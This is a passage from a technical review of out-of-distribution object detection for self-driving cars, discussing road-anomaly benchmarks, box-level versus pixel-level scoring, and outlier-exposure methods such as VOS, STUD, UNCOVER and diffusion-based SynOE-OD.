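| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | 100 | 262 | Pictures from the web |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | 412 | 388 | Staged |
| CODA | 2022 | 1,500 | 5,937 | Ordinary driving |
| OoDIS | 2024 | 787 | 1,735 | Staged and web |

Lost and Found (2016) contains images of objects such as lost cargo placed on roads, filmed with a camera setup similar to that of Cityscapes. The labels cover only the road and the obstacles, and some are questionable because they count bicycles and children as anomalies. Fishyscapes therefore relabelled a selection of the images and marked known classes outside the road as well. A separate part of Fishyscapes contains artificial anomalies.

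RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. RoadAnomaly21 consists of web images of animals and other unusual objects, including a flock of dozens of sheep. The objects can be any size and appear anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 shows mostly small objects that its makers placed on the road, usually one or two per image. Its evaluation covers only the drivable area, so a deer on the verge would not affect the score.

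CODA's makers took its images from three existing driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE), which they searched for objects that had appeared during normal driving. They consider about 90% of the labelled objects novel. Nekrasov and colleagues describe these objects as closer to the usual classes and fairly common on roads, and those in OoDIS as much less typical of streets.

Where the objects come from affects what a result means. Researchers who stage scenes can photograph dangerous obstacles without waiting for them to appear, and can keep the camera and streets close to those in the training data. But they can place only the objects they thought of, and frames from one recording repeat the same few objects. Web pictures have more variety, but they come from many cameras and countries, so the scene changes along with the object. People also tend to upload striking pictures. Objects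 from ordinary driving give the best idea of what a car will meet, though a collection of rare scenes doesn't show how often each object occurs per kilometre.

All of these sets are small for driving data. RoadAnomaly21 has only 100 images, so a few crowded ones can noticeably change the result. Each set also defines "unknown" differently. OoDIS treats the 19 Cityscapes classes as known, while BDD100K has only ten classes, so some objects that are known in OoDIS would be unknown to a BDD100K detector.

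### Why OoDIS scores boxes instead of pixels

Segmentation tests usually count pixels, so large objects affect the score more than small ones. Suppose an image shows a cow that covers 40,000 pixels and a distant cardboard box that covers 400. A model that marks only the cow finds 99% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the two objects. At motorway speed, the distant box may matter more, because the car still has time to avoid it.

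Counting pixels also doesn't show whether a model separates the members of a group. A single mask over thirty sheep can match the labelled pixels perfectly, but planning software needs each animal's position, since one may walk into the lane while the rest stay on the verge.

Nekrasov and colleagues therefore labelled every object individually, which increased the object count from 262 to 739 in RoadAnomaly21 and from 388 to 557 in RoadObstacle21. They compute AP for both boxes and masks at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, treating all unknown objects as one class. Each object counts equally regardless of size, and the test includes objects as small as ten pixels. The final score is an average over the three sets, weighted by their number of images. It excludes results on known classes and regions where the correct label is unclear, such as the backs of street signs.

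AP still favours large objects in another way, because the same position error lowers IoU more for a small box. If a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels is two pixels too far right and two too low, its IoU with the correct box is 0.92. A box of 10 by 10 pixels with the same error has an IoU of 0.47, which is below even the lowest threshold of 0.5. Both boxes would be accurate enough to warn a car of an obstacle. A low AP on OoDIS can therefore mean that a system overlooked the objects or that it located them imprecisely, and the results at a threshold of 0.5 help to distinguish these cases.

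### The first results on OoDIS

Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods designed to segment individual anomalies. U3HS uses no outside data and groups pixels in regions where the model is uncertain about the class. Mask2Anomaly adds COCO images to its training data as examples of anomalies, then joins neighbouring anomalous pixels into objects. UGainS starts similarly, but it then picks spread-out points in regions that seem to fit none of the known classes and uses SAM, a general segmentation model, to outline the object at each point.

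The table gives averages over the three test sets. Average recall is the share of objects for which the method returns a sufficiently accurate box, averaged over the IoU thresholds. The method may return up to 100 boxes per image.

| Method | Mask AP | Box AP | Box AP at IoU 0.5 | Average recall | Boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 25.19 | 11.14 | 16.75 | 41.45 | 12.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.73 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 19.45 | 9.7 |
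| U3HS | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.83 | 3.8 |

The best box AP is 11.14. For comparison, the Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K reaches about 31 on its known classes, although the two tests use different images. UGainS did best on Fishyscapes (15.55) and worst on the small obstacles of RoadObstacle21 (8.05). Much of the low AP is due to false boxes. OoDIS has an average of 2.2 labelled objects per image, but UGainS returned 12.4 boxes per image, so most boxes match no labelled object. The researchers used low score thresholds to obtain many predictions. Even so, average recall was only 41, and they conclude that most of the objects remain overlooked. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because average recall also falls when a box is on the object but fits it loosely.

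Masks scored considerably higher than boxes, probably because a few wrong pixels can greatly lower a box's IoU. Suppose a method correctly marks an object of 30 by 30 pixels but adds one stray pixel 30 pixels to the right. The mask's IoU is 900/901, or nearly 1, but the box around all the marked pixels is 60 pixels wide, so its IoU is 0.5. Mask2Anomaly's low box AP may therefore be due more to untidy edges than to missed objects.

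Results by object size confirm that a pixel measure would have hidden a serious weakness on small objects. For objects of more than 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly had a mask AP of 32.2 and UGainS had 17.4. For objects under 1,000 pixels (about 32 by 32), Mask2Anomaly fell to 1.3 and UGainS to 8.5.

### Open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors avoid one cause of missed objects because their list of classes isn't fixed. A model such as Grounding DINO turns a word or phrase, such as "deer", into a vector and compares it with vectors for regions of the image. It then outputs a box for each region that matches well enough. Testers call this zero-shot detection when the model has no extra training for the task.

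According to Nekrasov and colleagues, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann tested open-vocabulary detectors on an early version of OoDIS in 2024. These detectors clearly outperformed conventional methods such as VOS, but much room for improvement remained. The advantage is plausible because they can draw boxes around objects that a detector trained only on street classes would treat as background, and even a good OOD score can't add those missing boxes.

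The choice of prompt then becomes part of the system. If the tester types "deer, mattress, tyre", the model will search for these objects, but someone has to think of them beforehand. A more general phrase such as "obstacle on the road" could cover objects that nobody listed. It would also fit parked cars and traffic cones, so the system would have to remove boxes on known classes. A tester who tries several prompts on the test images and reports the best one will overestimate how well the system works on a new road. For a fair comparison, the tester should choose the prompt using only the validation images, which OoDIS provides separately.

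### Checking a detector's labels with SAM 3

A promptable model can also check the boxes of an ordinary detector. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3, a successor of SAM that finds and outlines all objects matching a phrase. After the detector processes the image, the method prompts SAM 3 with the name of each class the detector reported. A detected box counts as known if SAM 3 returns an object of that class with a sufficient score and an IoU of at least 0.2 with the box, and as unknown otherwise. In the paper's example, the detector labels an elephant as a cow, but SAM 3 finds no cow there, so the method marks the box as unknown.

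With a Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, this gave an FPR95 of 5.3% on the full COCO set and 3.3% on OpenImages. RONIN, an earlier zero-shot method that repaints each object according to its label and compares the result with the original, had 57.9% and 44.4%. The check takes about a tenth of a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow to run on every frame from a car's camera unless the car has similar hardware to spare.

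These are excellent results for checking labels, but the method prompts SAM 3 only for things the detector has reported, so objects the detector misses stay without a box. In the tests on COCO and OpenImages, the detector found nothing in 37% to 76% of the pictures, depending on its training data and the test set, and SAM 3's detection step did not run on those pictures. Görnhardt and colleagues note that this saves computation, but it also means that the method's near-perfect scores leave out all objects in those pictures.

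The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which known and unknown objects can appear together. They used the whole COCO validation set with a detector trained on the twenty Pascal VOC classes, and compared each detected box with the labelled objects. FPR95 rose to 16%, from 6.6% for the same detector in the usual benchmark. Without the required overlap of 0.2, it was 21%, because a real cow elsewhere in the picture could confirm a wrong "cow" label. In the usual benchmark, dropping the overlap requirement instead improves the results, another sign that the benchmark doesn't test location. Even this test excluded boxes that matched no labelled object and did not count overlooked objects as errors.

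Their analysis of false alarms points to another problem with the benchmark, which counts every rejected box on Pascal VOC images as a false alarm, even if the detector was wrong. At the usual threshold, the method rejected 5% of all boxes on these images. This comprised 4.73% of all boxes where the detector had made an ordinary error, such as naming the wrong class or drawing a box where there was no object, and only 0.27% where SAM 3 had failed to confirm a correctly detected object. A car would benefit from most of these rejections.

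### Whether a familiar object can count as unknown

An object that counts as unknown in a test may be familiar to a large pretrained model. A deer is not on the class list of a BDD100K detector, so by the usual definition it is an unknown object. But Grounding DINO and SAM 3 learned from huge collections of images and phrases that almost certainly include deer. Finding a deer on a road therefore shows that such a model can recognise a familiar animal in an unusual place, but not that it would find a kind of object absent from its training data.

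The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a car to avoid deer. A developer can legitimately use a model that can already recognize thousands of objects, which leaves fewer objects unfamiliar to the whole system. The distinction matters when the developer uses the same result as evidence about objects that nobody anticipated, because high recall on deer, sheep and cardboard boxes is only weak evidence about those.

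OoDIS entrants train on the 19 Cityscapes classes and may add other data, such as COCO, to create artificial anomalies, but Nekrasov and colleagues expect them not to teach the model explicitly to segment the unknown objects. COCO contains cows and sheep, which also appear in RoadAnomaly21, so Mask2Anomaly and UGainS, which used COCO, were probably trained on some of the kinds of animals in the test. UGainS also benefited from SAM's much larger training set. The difference between these methods and U3HS, which used neither COCO nor SAM, is therefore partly due to training data.

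Large models may also have seen the test pictures themselves during training. RoadAnomaly21 consists of pictures from the web, as do the collections that these models learn from, and a caption there could have named the animal in the photograph. Models are less likely to have seen staged pictures that their makers have kept private, although these often show everyday items, which a model may know from other pictures.

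SAM3-O2D2 depends on familiarity in a different way. To reject the label "cow" for an elephant, SAM 3 must recognize cows precisely, but it doesn't have to name the elephant. Training on elephants probably still helps it avoid the confusion. Görnhardt and colleagues show one error in which the detector labeled a pineapple a potted plant and SAM 3 accepted the label. If an object resembles nothing in SAM 3's training data, its wrong label might be easy to reject, or SAM 3 might accept whichever label fits the object's outline. The tests on COCO and OpenImages can't show which happens, because these datasets contain mostly common objects.

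Testers could better judge whether a model finds unknown objects by reporting recall separately for objects that are common, rare and apparently absent in the pretraining data. If those data are not public, testers could build new objects with unusual shapes and photograph the same road with and without them. They could then use the pictures without the objects to measure how many boxes are false alarms, and the pictures with them to check whether the model can find objects it has no label for.

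## Training with outliers from feature space or other images

Most of the detectors tested so far learned only from labelled objects of known classes. Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and trains the model to treat them differently from known ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed it in 2018 for models that classify a whole input, where an outlier can be another photograph. A detector needs outliers the size of a bounding box. Researchers calculate them as artificial feature vectors, copy them from other photographs, or paint them into street scenes with diffusion models.

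### Which label the outlier gets

Each added object also needs a training target, and the choice of target largely determines what the car will do. Suppose a detector with the classes car and pedestrian places a candidate box on a deer, with raw scores of 1 for background, 0 for car and 3 for pedestrian. After softmax, the pedestrian score is 0.84, so the detector reports a pedestrian.

If the developer labels deer as background, the penalty for this box is −log 0.11, or about 2.2, and training reduces it by raising the background value. The "pedestrian" box disappears, so the planning software stops predicting that the deer will walk like a person, but it also receives no camera detection that would make it brake.

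The developer can instead add an "unknown" class. The network gets one more output, and the deer also counts as an object when the network learns where to place boxes. If training succeeds, the network draws a box marked "unknown" around the deer. It may also draw such boxes around shadows and road markings, and it may label odd-looking vehicles "unknown" instead of assigning them to a known class.

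A third target is high uncertainty. In the original method, a classifier learns to spread its shares evenly over the known classes. With ten classes, no share would exceed 0.1, so a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.40 would delete the box, as it would a box labelled background. To keep the box and mark it as unknown, the detector needs a measure of uncertainty separate from the class shares, such as the energy score.

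Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, measured how much an obstacle detector suffers when unlabelled objects are treated as background in training. They trained two detectors, each with an extra class, on street scenes containing 15,604 artificial objects. When they left 2,741 of these objects in the images without labels, so that they counted as background, AP on RoadAnomaly21 fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for one detector and from 29.3 to 20.1 for the other. When they removed the same objects from the images instead, AP fell only to 25.8 and 28.4. Most of the loss therefore came from training on the objects as background, not from having fewer examples. Ordinary driving data have the same problem, because they contain unlabelled bins and trailers that also count as background.

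### How VOS makes and uses its outliers

VOS, which Du and colleagues introduced together with the usual benchmark, trains a detector to be highly uncertain about outliers. It needs no pictures of unknown objects because it creates the outliers in feature space, in five steps.

1. The detector processes ordinary training images, and the program collects the feature vector of each labelled object just before the class outputs.
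2. For each class k, the program calculates the average μ_k and the covariance Σ of these vectors, which define a bell curve in many dimensions.
3. It draws random vectors v from each curve and keeps only those in regions of low density, where N(v; μ_k, Σ) is below a small limit ε.
4. It passes these virtual outliers, along with the vectors of real objects, through the class outputs and calculates the energy E of each.
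5. It adds a penalty to the training loss if an outlier looks known or a known object looks like an outlier.

For example, a single feature might average 10 for cars, with a standard deviation of 2. If ε is the density 2.5 standard deviations from the average, sampled values below 5 or above 15 become outliers. These are about 1.2% of the draws.

Real detectors use many more features, and small deviations across them add up. With 1,000 independent features, a typical car vector already lies about 31.6 standard deviations from the average. The most distant 1% of car vectors begin at about 33.3, only 5% further out. The virtual outliers therefore form a thin layer around each known class and do not resemble any particular animal or piece of cargo. A boundary drawn tightly around cars and pedestrians is intended to exclude deer and mattresses too, but it can't exclude a deer whose box-head features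 are almost the same as a pedestrian's.

The penalty in the fifth step uses a logistic function, which turns the energy into a probability that the box contains a known object:

p_known = 1 / (1 + exp(θ × E))

L_uncertainty = average of −log(1 − p_known) over outliers + average of −log p_known over known objects

Training learns the slope θ and adds this loss, multiplied by a small weight, to the ordinary detection loss. With θ = 1, the car from the earlier example (energy −3.05) has a p_known of 0.95. The penalty at this energy is 0.05 for a real car and 3.1 for a virtual outlier. To reduce the outlier's penalty to 0.3, the network must raise the outlier's energy to about 1, which requires raw values of about −1.7 for both car and pedestrian.

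A virtual outlier is a list of numbers with no position in any image. It enters the network after the first stage has proposed its regions, so it can't train that stage to propose a region around an unknown object such as a bin. Ilyas and colleagues point out that these outliers affect how the detector classifies a box but not whether it proposes one.

VOS can still change the final list of boxes, because the energy covers only the known classes and the uncertainty loss sets no target for the background output. If the background output stays at 1 while the car and pedestrian outputs fall to −1.7, the background share rises to 0.88 and the box disappears. VOS could therefore remove boxes from unknown objects. The comparison by Montoya and colleagues shows no sign that this happens often, since their VOS detector left slightly fewer pictures without a box than the ordinary detector.

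### STUD takes outliers from video

Random vectors may not resemble anything on a road. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore takes features from driving videos, which contain many unlabelled things such as billboards, traffic cones and street lights. For each known object in a frame, its method, STUD, takes candidate boxes from three nearby frames. It discards the boxes with the lowest and highest energies, because these are likely to be known objects or plain background. It then averages the features of the remaining boxes, giving more weight to those that differ most from the known object. This average serves as an artificial unknown object, and the training loss has the same form as in VOS.

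With a BDD100K detector and COCO pictures as unknowns, STUD had an FPR95 of 52%, compared with 78% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. AP on the known classes fell slightly, from 31.0 to 30.5. The videos may explain only part of the gain. When Du and colleagues replaced the video features with known objects' features plus random noise, AUROC was 83.6, compared with 85.7 for STUD. The gap was larger on nuImages pictures, where AUROC was 71.5 with the noise and 75.7 for STUD.

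They also tried giving the same outliers an extra class, and AUROC on the COCO pictures fell to 59.4. They suggest the extra class made classification harder. Another possible reason is that each outlier is an average of several candidate boxes, so a class trained on them may not fit any real object. The result is evidence against an extra class for outliers of this kind, but weaker evidence against one for outliers that appear as whole objects in an image, where the detector also learns to locate them.

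### VOS on real road obstacles

Ilyas and colleagues retrained VOS on front-camera images from nuImages and tested it on real road scenes with labelled unknown objects. For comparison, they trained an ordinary detector (the "ID-only detector" in the table) on the same known classes and counted all its boxes as "unknown", whatever class it reported.

| Test set | Detector | Unknown objects found | Recall | False boxes |
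|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | ID-only | 142 of 557 | 25.5% | 144 |
| RoadObstacle21 | VOS | 16 of 557 | 2.9% | 17 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | ID-only | 445 of 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | VOS | 291 of 731 | 39.8% | 2,359 |
| Lost and Found | ID-only | 553 of 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 |
| Lost and Found | VOS | 334 of 1,928 | 17.3% | 921 |

VOS found fewer unknown objects than the ID-only detector on all three test sets, although the two were about equally good on their known classes, with an AP of 42.0 for VOS and 42.2 for the ID-only detector. VOS's AUROC on the usual benchmark does not reflect this lower recall. However, a larger share of VOS's boxes were correct on two of the three sets. On Lost and Found, for example, 27% of its boxes were on unknown objects, compared with 12% for the ID-only detector. On RoadAnomaly21, the ID-only detector drew about 68 false boxes per image,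 so its recall of 61% would be of little use in a car.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the two detectors may have been scored differently. A "pedestrian" box on an obstacle counts as a detection for the ID-only detector. If only boxes marked as unknown count for VOS, some of its misses may be obstacles that it boxed but accepted as known. The detectors may also differ in design, since VOS was built on Faster R-CNN and the ID-only detector appears to be a newer transformer model. The researchers were also comparing VOS with their own method. Still, VOS does not look suitable for finding obstacles. Even the ID-only detector missed three quarters of the objects in RoadObstacle21, and virtual outliers don't train a detector to find such objects.

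### Objects pasted from other photographs

An object pasted into a training image has a position and an outline, so it can train every part of a detector. In 2022, Du and colleagues wrote that an earlier method for generating outliers as pixels could not work for detectors, because a scene contains both known and unknown objects. Pasting avoids this problem because the program can label the pixels it replaced separately from the cars around them.

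AnomalyMix is a widely used way of doing this for segmentation models. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a modified version. The program cuts an object out of a COCO photograph, choosing a class that Cityscapes does not have. It resizes the object at random, pastes it at a random place in a Cityscapes image and marks its pixels as unknown. A small network then learns to separate the features of pasted pixels from those of original ones. If both groups have equal weight, its output gives an estimate of a likelihood ratio:

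p_pasted(x) / p_original(x) = P(pasted | x) / (1 − P(pasted | x))

This kind of training is risky because the network learns whatever distinguishes pasted pixels from original ones, even if the difference has nothing to do with the object. Suppose 90% of pasted patches have an unnaturally sharp edge, compared with 1% of original patches. In the formula, an edge then gives a ratio of 90. A patch without one gives 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, which counts as evidence that the patch is familiar. A real mattress on the road has no such edge, so this training would make it look more familiar.

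Random resizing produces a similar clue. On a flat road, the point where an object touches the ground in the image determines its distance and therefore how large it should appear. With a camera 1.2 metres above the road and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object whose base is 40 pixels below the horizon is 60 metres away. At that distance, a deer 1.5 metres tall covers 50 pixels. If the program makes the deer 300 pixels tall, it appears to be nine metres tall. A detector trained on many such images could learn to identify unknown objects by their impossible sizes.

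Lighting can also reveal that an object was pasted in. A dog photographed indoors with a flash has no shadow on the road and may be sharper or warmer in colour than the street around it. Its position is often wrong too, since random placement may put it in the sky or halfway up a building. But random placement keeps the model from simply learning to mark whatever lies in the middle of the lane.

Careful blending reduces these clues but may leave traces that people can't see. Pasting known objects in the same way addresses the problem more directly. If the program also pastes COCO cars and keeps the label "car", a sharp edge or a missing shadow no longer predicts that an object is unknown. To check whether a trained model relies on these clues, a tester can paste ordinary cars into test images and count how many the model marks as unknown.

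Hölle and colleagues accept that pasted objects are imperfect stand-ins and try to limit the network's confidence in them. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, and the probability depends on both:

P(pasted | x) = (e_pasted + 1) / (e_pasted + e_original + 2)

With evidence of 8 for "pasted" and 0 for "original", the probability is 0.9. With no evidence for either, it is 0.5. Training discourages evidence for wrong answers, so that features unlike anything in the training data don't automatically get an extreme score. The largest improvement came on a version of Lost and Found whose boxes and pallets differ considerably from COCO's objects. At a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the share of normal pixels wrongly marked as anomalous fell from 6.6% with ordinary training to 1.2%. Pixel-level AP rose from 73.7 to 80.9. Both versions learned from pasted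 objects, so the comparison measures the benefit of the more cautious training but not the harm from the artefacts.

### UNCOVER

*UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) adds whole photographs from other datasets instead of cut-out objects. It trains YOLOX, a fast one-stage detector, to recognise eight known classes in Cityscapes or BDD100K. Its augmentation, Mosaic+, extends Mosaic, a common technique that joins four training images into one. In Mosaic+, two of the four images are street scenes and the other two come from COCO or LVIS, which labels COCO photographs with a much longer list of classes.

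Known objects in the borrowed photographs, such as cars and people, keep their usual labels, and every other labelled object gets the extra class "unknown". Because the photographs contain both known and unknown objects, the detector can't tell them apart by the style of the picture alone. The objects also keep their natural shadows and surroundings.

Only the borrowed parts of the mosaic have labels for unknown objects, while a bin in the street scenes still counts as background. A detector could therefore learn to report unknown objects in the borrowed images and ignore them on roads. Schmarje and colleagues try to reduce this difference with Mixup, which blends the whole mosaic with another street scene. In an even blend, a giraffe from COCO appears half transparent over a road. The training loss also gives the "unknown" class a weight of 10, compared with 0.4 to 1 for the known classes.

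The extra class may still learn only the objects that COCO or LVIS label. UNCOVER therefore adds a second output to each box, the occupancy score, which estimates how much of the box contains objects of any labelled class. Its training target is

t_occ = area of the predicted box covered by labelled boxes / total area of the predicted box

Suppose a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels lies between two cars whose labelled boxes are the same size, and overlaps each by 40 pixels in width. Its IoU with either car is only 0.25, so a score based on fit would be low. But the two labelled boxes cover 80% of its area, so its occupancy target is 0.8. A box on empty road has a target of 0. The network can thus learn whether something is there even when it can't place the box well, as is usual with an unfamiliar object.

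In use, YOLOX multiplies each box's highest class score by its estimate of whether the box contains an object, and discards the box if the product is below 0.01. UNCOVER then labels a discarded box as an unknown object if its occupancy score is at least 0.01. Both limits are very low, and in the tests each image could have up to 100 boxes marked as unknown, many more than a car could react to.

The table shows the share of unknown objects found within those 100 boxes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. UNCOVER used LVIS as its source of unknown objects. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO are open-vocabulary detectors, which the researchers prompted with a long list of things that might appear on a road.

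| Detector | Images per second | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Fishyscapes | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCOVER, trained on Cityscapes | 26 | 15.7% | 39.4% | 58.6% | 77.8% |
| UNCOVER, trained on BDD100K | 26 | 17.9% | 84.4% | 55.8% | 88.9% |
| YOLO-World | 31 | 12.2% | 29.2% | 33.7% | 62.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 6 | 30.5% | 78.4% | 74.0% | 93.3% |

UNCOVER found more unknown objects than YOLO-World on all four sets and ran at a similar speed. Grounding DINO usually found more than UNCOVER but was over four times slower. Figures were low for Cityscapes, where the unknown objects are bins, buggies, trailers and the like, which are often small and partly hidden in the background.

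The "unknown" objects in the BDD100K column are traffic signs and traffic lights, which the researchers left out of the known classes. LVIS has labels for both, so this column mainly tests whether a detector can recognise the kinds of object that appear in the borrowed photographs when they occur in a street scene. The RoadObstacle21 figures are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the researchers tested on only 45 objects. If so, each object changes recall by 2.2 points.

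Schmarje and colleagues also removed the extra class and the occupancy score in turn. The false positive rate covers only the road surface and is in parts per thousand.

| Version | Recall, Cityscapes | False positives, Cityscapes | Recall, Fishyscapes | False positives, Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNCOVER | 15.7% | 6.0 | 58.6% | 12.6 |
| Without the extra class | 13.6% | 0.3 | 48.1% | 0.8 |
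| Without the occupancy score | 8.4% | 21.3 | 55.8% | 20.9 |

They call the loss of recall without the extra class severe and attribute the lower false positive rate to the smaller number of detections. But on Fishyscapes, recall fell by less than a fifth while false positives fell by 94%. A developer who worries about needless braking might well prefer the version with the occupancy score alone. On Cityscapes, that version found more unknown objects than the one with only the extra class and produced about one seventieth as many false positives. In every version, AP on the known classes stayed close to the 36.0 of an ordinary YOLOX.

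On Fishyscapes, occupancy also worked better than two other ways of judging whether a box contains an object. Recall was 58.6% with occupancy, 52.5% with a predicted IoU and 48.6% with YOLOX's objectness score. On BDD100K, the three were practically equal.

The choice of labels for the borrowed photographs also seems to matter. Recall on Fishyscapes was 49.7% with COCO's labels, about nine points lower than with LVIS's. Schmarje and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of objects in LVIS. Its longer list of classes may also help because it leaves fewer objects unlabelled, and the detector learns to ignore unlabelled objects. On RoadObstacle21, recall was higher with COCO's labels, but only by two objects if there were 45 in total.

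None of these comparisons removes Mosaic+ or Mixup, so it is unclear how much the combined images contribute, or whether adding ordinary COCO photographs to the training set would work as well.

The remaining false boxes often lie on shadows or markings, which look like objects but are flat. A further filter can remove some of these boxes if the car has depth measurements. On a flat road, distance increases steadily from each row of pixels to the one above, whereas the front of an upright object is at nearly the same distance all the way up. The filter keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth. With depth from a stereo camera, the filter lowered the false positive rate of the Cityscapes-trained UNCOVER by about a quarter on both test sets without reducing recall. It mainly affects nearby boxes, because differences in depth are too hard to measure far away. The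 filter might also remove a box around a plank lying flat on the road, so its effect on low obstacles would need a separate test.

### Training a detector to suppress false detections

UNCOVER adds unknown objects during training so that the detector will report them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem of hallucinations, where a detector confidently reports a known class but only something unfamiliar is present.

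In the later journal version, Wu and colleagues fine-tune a trained detector on synthetic outliers that resemble its known classes. The training suppresses objectness on these outliers, so the detector learns not to report them as objects. This has the same effect as the background label, and the method adds no "unknown" class.

Outliers that resemble known classes are a sensible choice for training. If a detector already gives a spoon a background share of 0.99, the penalty is only 0.01 and the spoon barely changes the network. The deer that it classified as a pedestrian has a penalty of 2.2 and changes the network much more. A modest number of such look-alikes can move the boundary where most of the errors occur. Wu and colleagues report that the method also works with only a few examples.

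The method reduced hallucinated boxes by a reported 91% for a YOLO model trained on BDD100K, and it also worked for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. The 91% figure doesn't measure whether the car still notices the obstacle.

Removing the box can make the car safer or less safe, depending on what the box was on. If the detector reports a pedestrian because of a person printed on the side of a bus, the box is dangerous and the detector should treat the picture as background. If the box is on a deer in the lane, removing it may take away the planning software's only warning, and Schmarje and colleagues note that overlooking such an object can be worse than misnaming it. A car that also finds obstacles with lidar or another separate system can suppress these boxes more safely than one that relies only on the camera detector.

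Suppression could also make the detector miss unusual known objects, because the outliers are designed to lie close to the known classes. A detector that learns to ignore a scarecrow may become less sure about a person in a loose coat. Mistakenly including known objects in the outlier set would make this worse. If they were as common there as in the usual test pictures, where they make up as much as 13%, the training would directly teach the detector to overlook people and cars. Average AP might barely drop if only a few unusual-looking people or vehicles were affected, so developers would need to compare recall on those before and after fine-tuning.

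## Generating unknown objects in street scenes with diffusion models

Several research groups use an image generator to draw the unknown object into the street scene, to avoid the mismatches that show an object was pasted in. The generator can match the object's colours and shadows to the street.

### How text-guided inpainting works

The generators are diffusion models, neural networks that make pictures by removing noise. In training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε:

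x_noisy = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture and a text describing the original, and learns to estimate the noise. Suppose a is 0.64, and one pixel has a value of 0.5 and noise of −0.4. Its noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the network estimates the noise correctly, solving the formula for x recovers 0.5. When a is close to 0, almost none of the picture remains, and the network must rely on the text and on what pictures usually look like. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little in each of many steps.

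Inpainting does this in one part of an existing image. The user marks a region and names an object, for example "a deer". The program fills the region with noise and keeps the rest of the image. At every step the network receives the surrounding street scene along with the text, so it tends to match the deer's colours to the evening light and to place its hooves on the road.

### Advantages over pasting, and new errors

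De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) report in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* that the widely used diffusion model Stable Diffusion adapts an object's lighting to the scene, most visibly at night. It also tends to paint a bird much smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region. Their pipeline, POC, uses a segmentation model to find "the road" and marks a region there, so that a cat does not float in front of a building. People shown pairs of images found the guided position more realistic in 43% of cases and a random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. The difference is modest partly because the road fills much of each image, so random positions often fall on it too.

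Stable Diffusion also changes details that it should leave alone, such as lane markings. POC limits this by blending the two images:

result = m × inpainted image + (1 − m) × original image

The weight m is 1 on the new object and falls gradually to 0 around it. The result keeps a shadow at the animal's feet, while lane markings further away come from the original photograph.

Inpainting only partly solves the problem of size, because the model tends to fill the whole marked region. If a program marks a region 300 pixels tall for an object 60 metres away, the model may again produce a nine-metre deer. The object can also be incomplete. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, selected their best generated images by hand and rejected those with unnatural colours or fragments such as an animal's head without a body. Sometimes the model ignores the text prompt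 and leaves an empty stretch of road empty, or paints another car where it should have replaced one. Labelling that car "unknown" would train the detector to treat cars as unknown objects, so a large training set needs an automatic check.

### The SynOE-OD pipeline

Ilyas and colleagues, who found that VOS missed most road obstacles, built SynOE-OD to train a detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and received 90 classes. About two thirds are animals, such as deer, sheep and manatees. The rest include "monster" but are mostly household items or debris, such as sofas, crates, cardboard and tyres.

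The street scenes come from the front cameras of nuImages. In each scene, the program picks known objects to replace or free stretches of road to fill. It cuts out a square of 128, 256 or 512 pixels, depending on the object's size, and enlarges it to 512 pixels, the size Stable Diffusion was designed for. The model paints one of the 90 classes into the square, and the program shrinks the result and puts it back. The square is larger than the known object's box, which gives the model some of the surroundings to match. The centres of two squares in the same image are at least 512 pixels apart.

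Replacing a known object puts the new one where traffic appears, but a hamster that replaces a car may be as large as the car. On free road, the program places boxes of fixed sizes at random, which produces isolated obstacles much like those in RoadObstacle21.

The new object rarely fills the old box. If a car's box is 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a penguin in its place is 50 wide and 100 tall, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues therefore give Grounding DINO the square and the name of the new object, and use the box it returns. They search only the square because Grounding DINO often misses the object in the full image. Without this correction, the trained detector scored close to zero on real obstacles.

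To check whether Stable Diffusion regenerated the original kind of object instead of replacing it, the program prompts Grounding DINO with the names of the new and original objects, such as "penguin" and "car". If Grounding DINO detects a car, the program restores the original pixels and label. Stable Diffusion generated another car in 1,307 of the 9,952 places (13%) where it should have replaced one. A simple overlap check would miss this error because the new car is in the same place as the old one.

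Restoring these regions removes the regenerated cars labelled "car", so every generated object left in the training set is labelled unknown. A model can then learn to detect traces of the generator instead of unknown objects, just as it can learn to detect the sharp edges of pasted objects. De Jorge and colleagues guard against this shortcut in their test images by inpainting cars and people as well. Real obstacles have no such traces, so the shortcut can't explain good results on them, but it could make those results worse.

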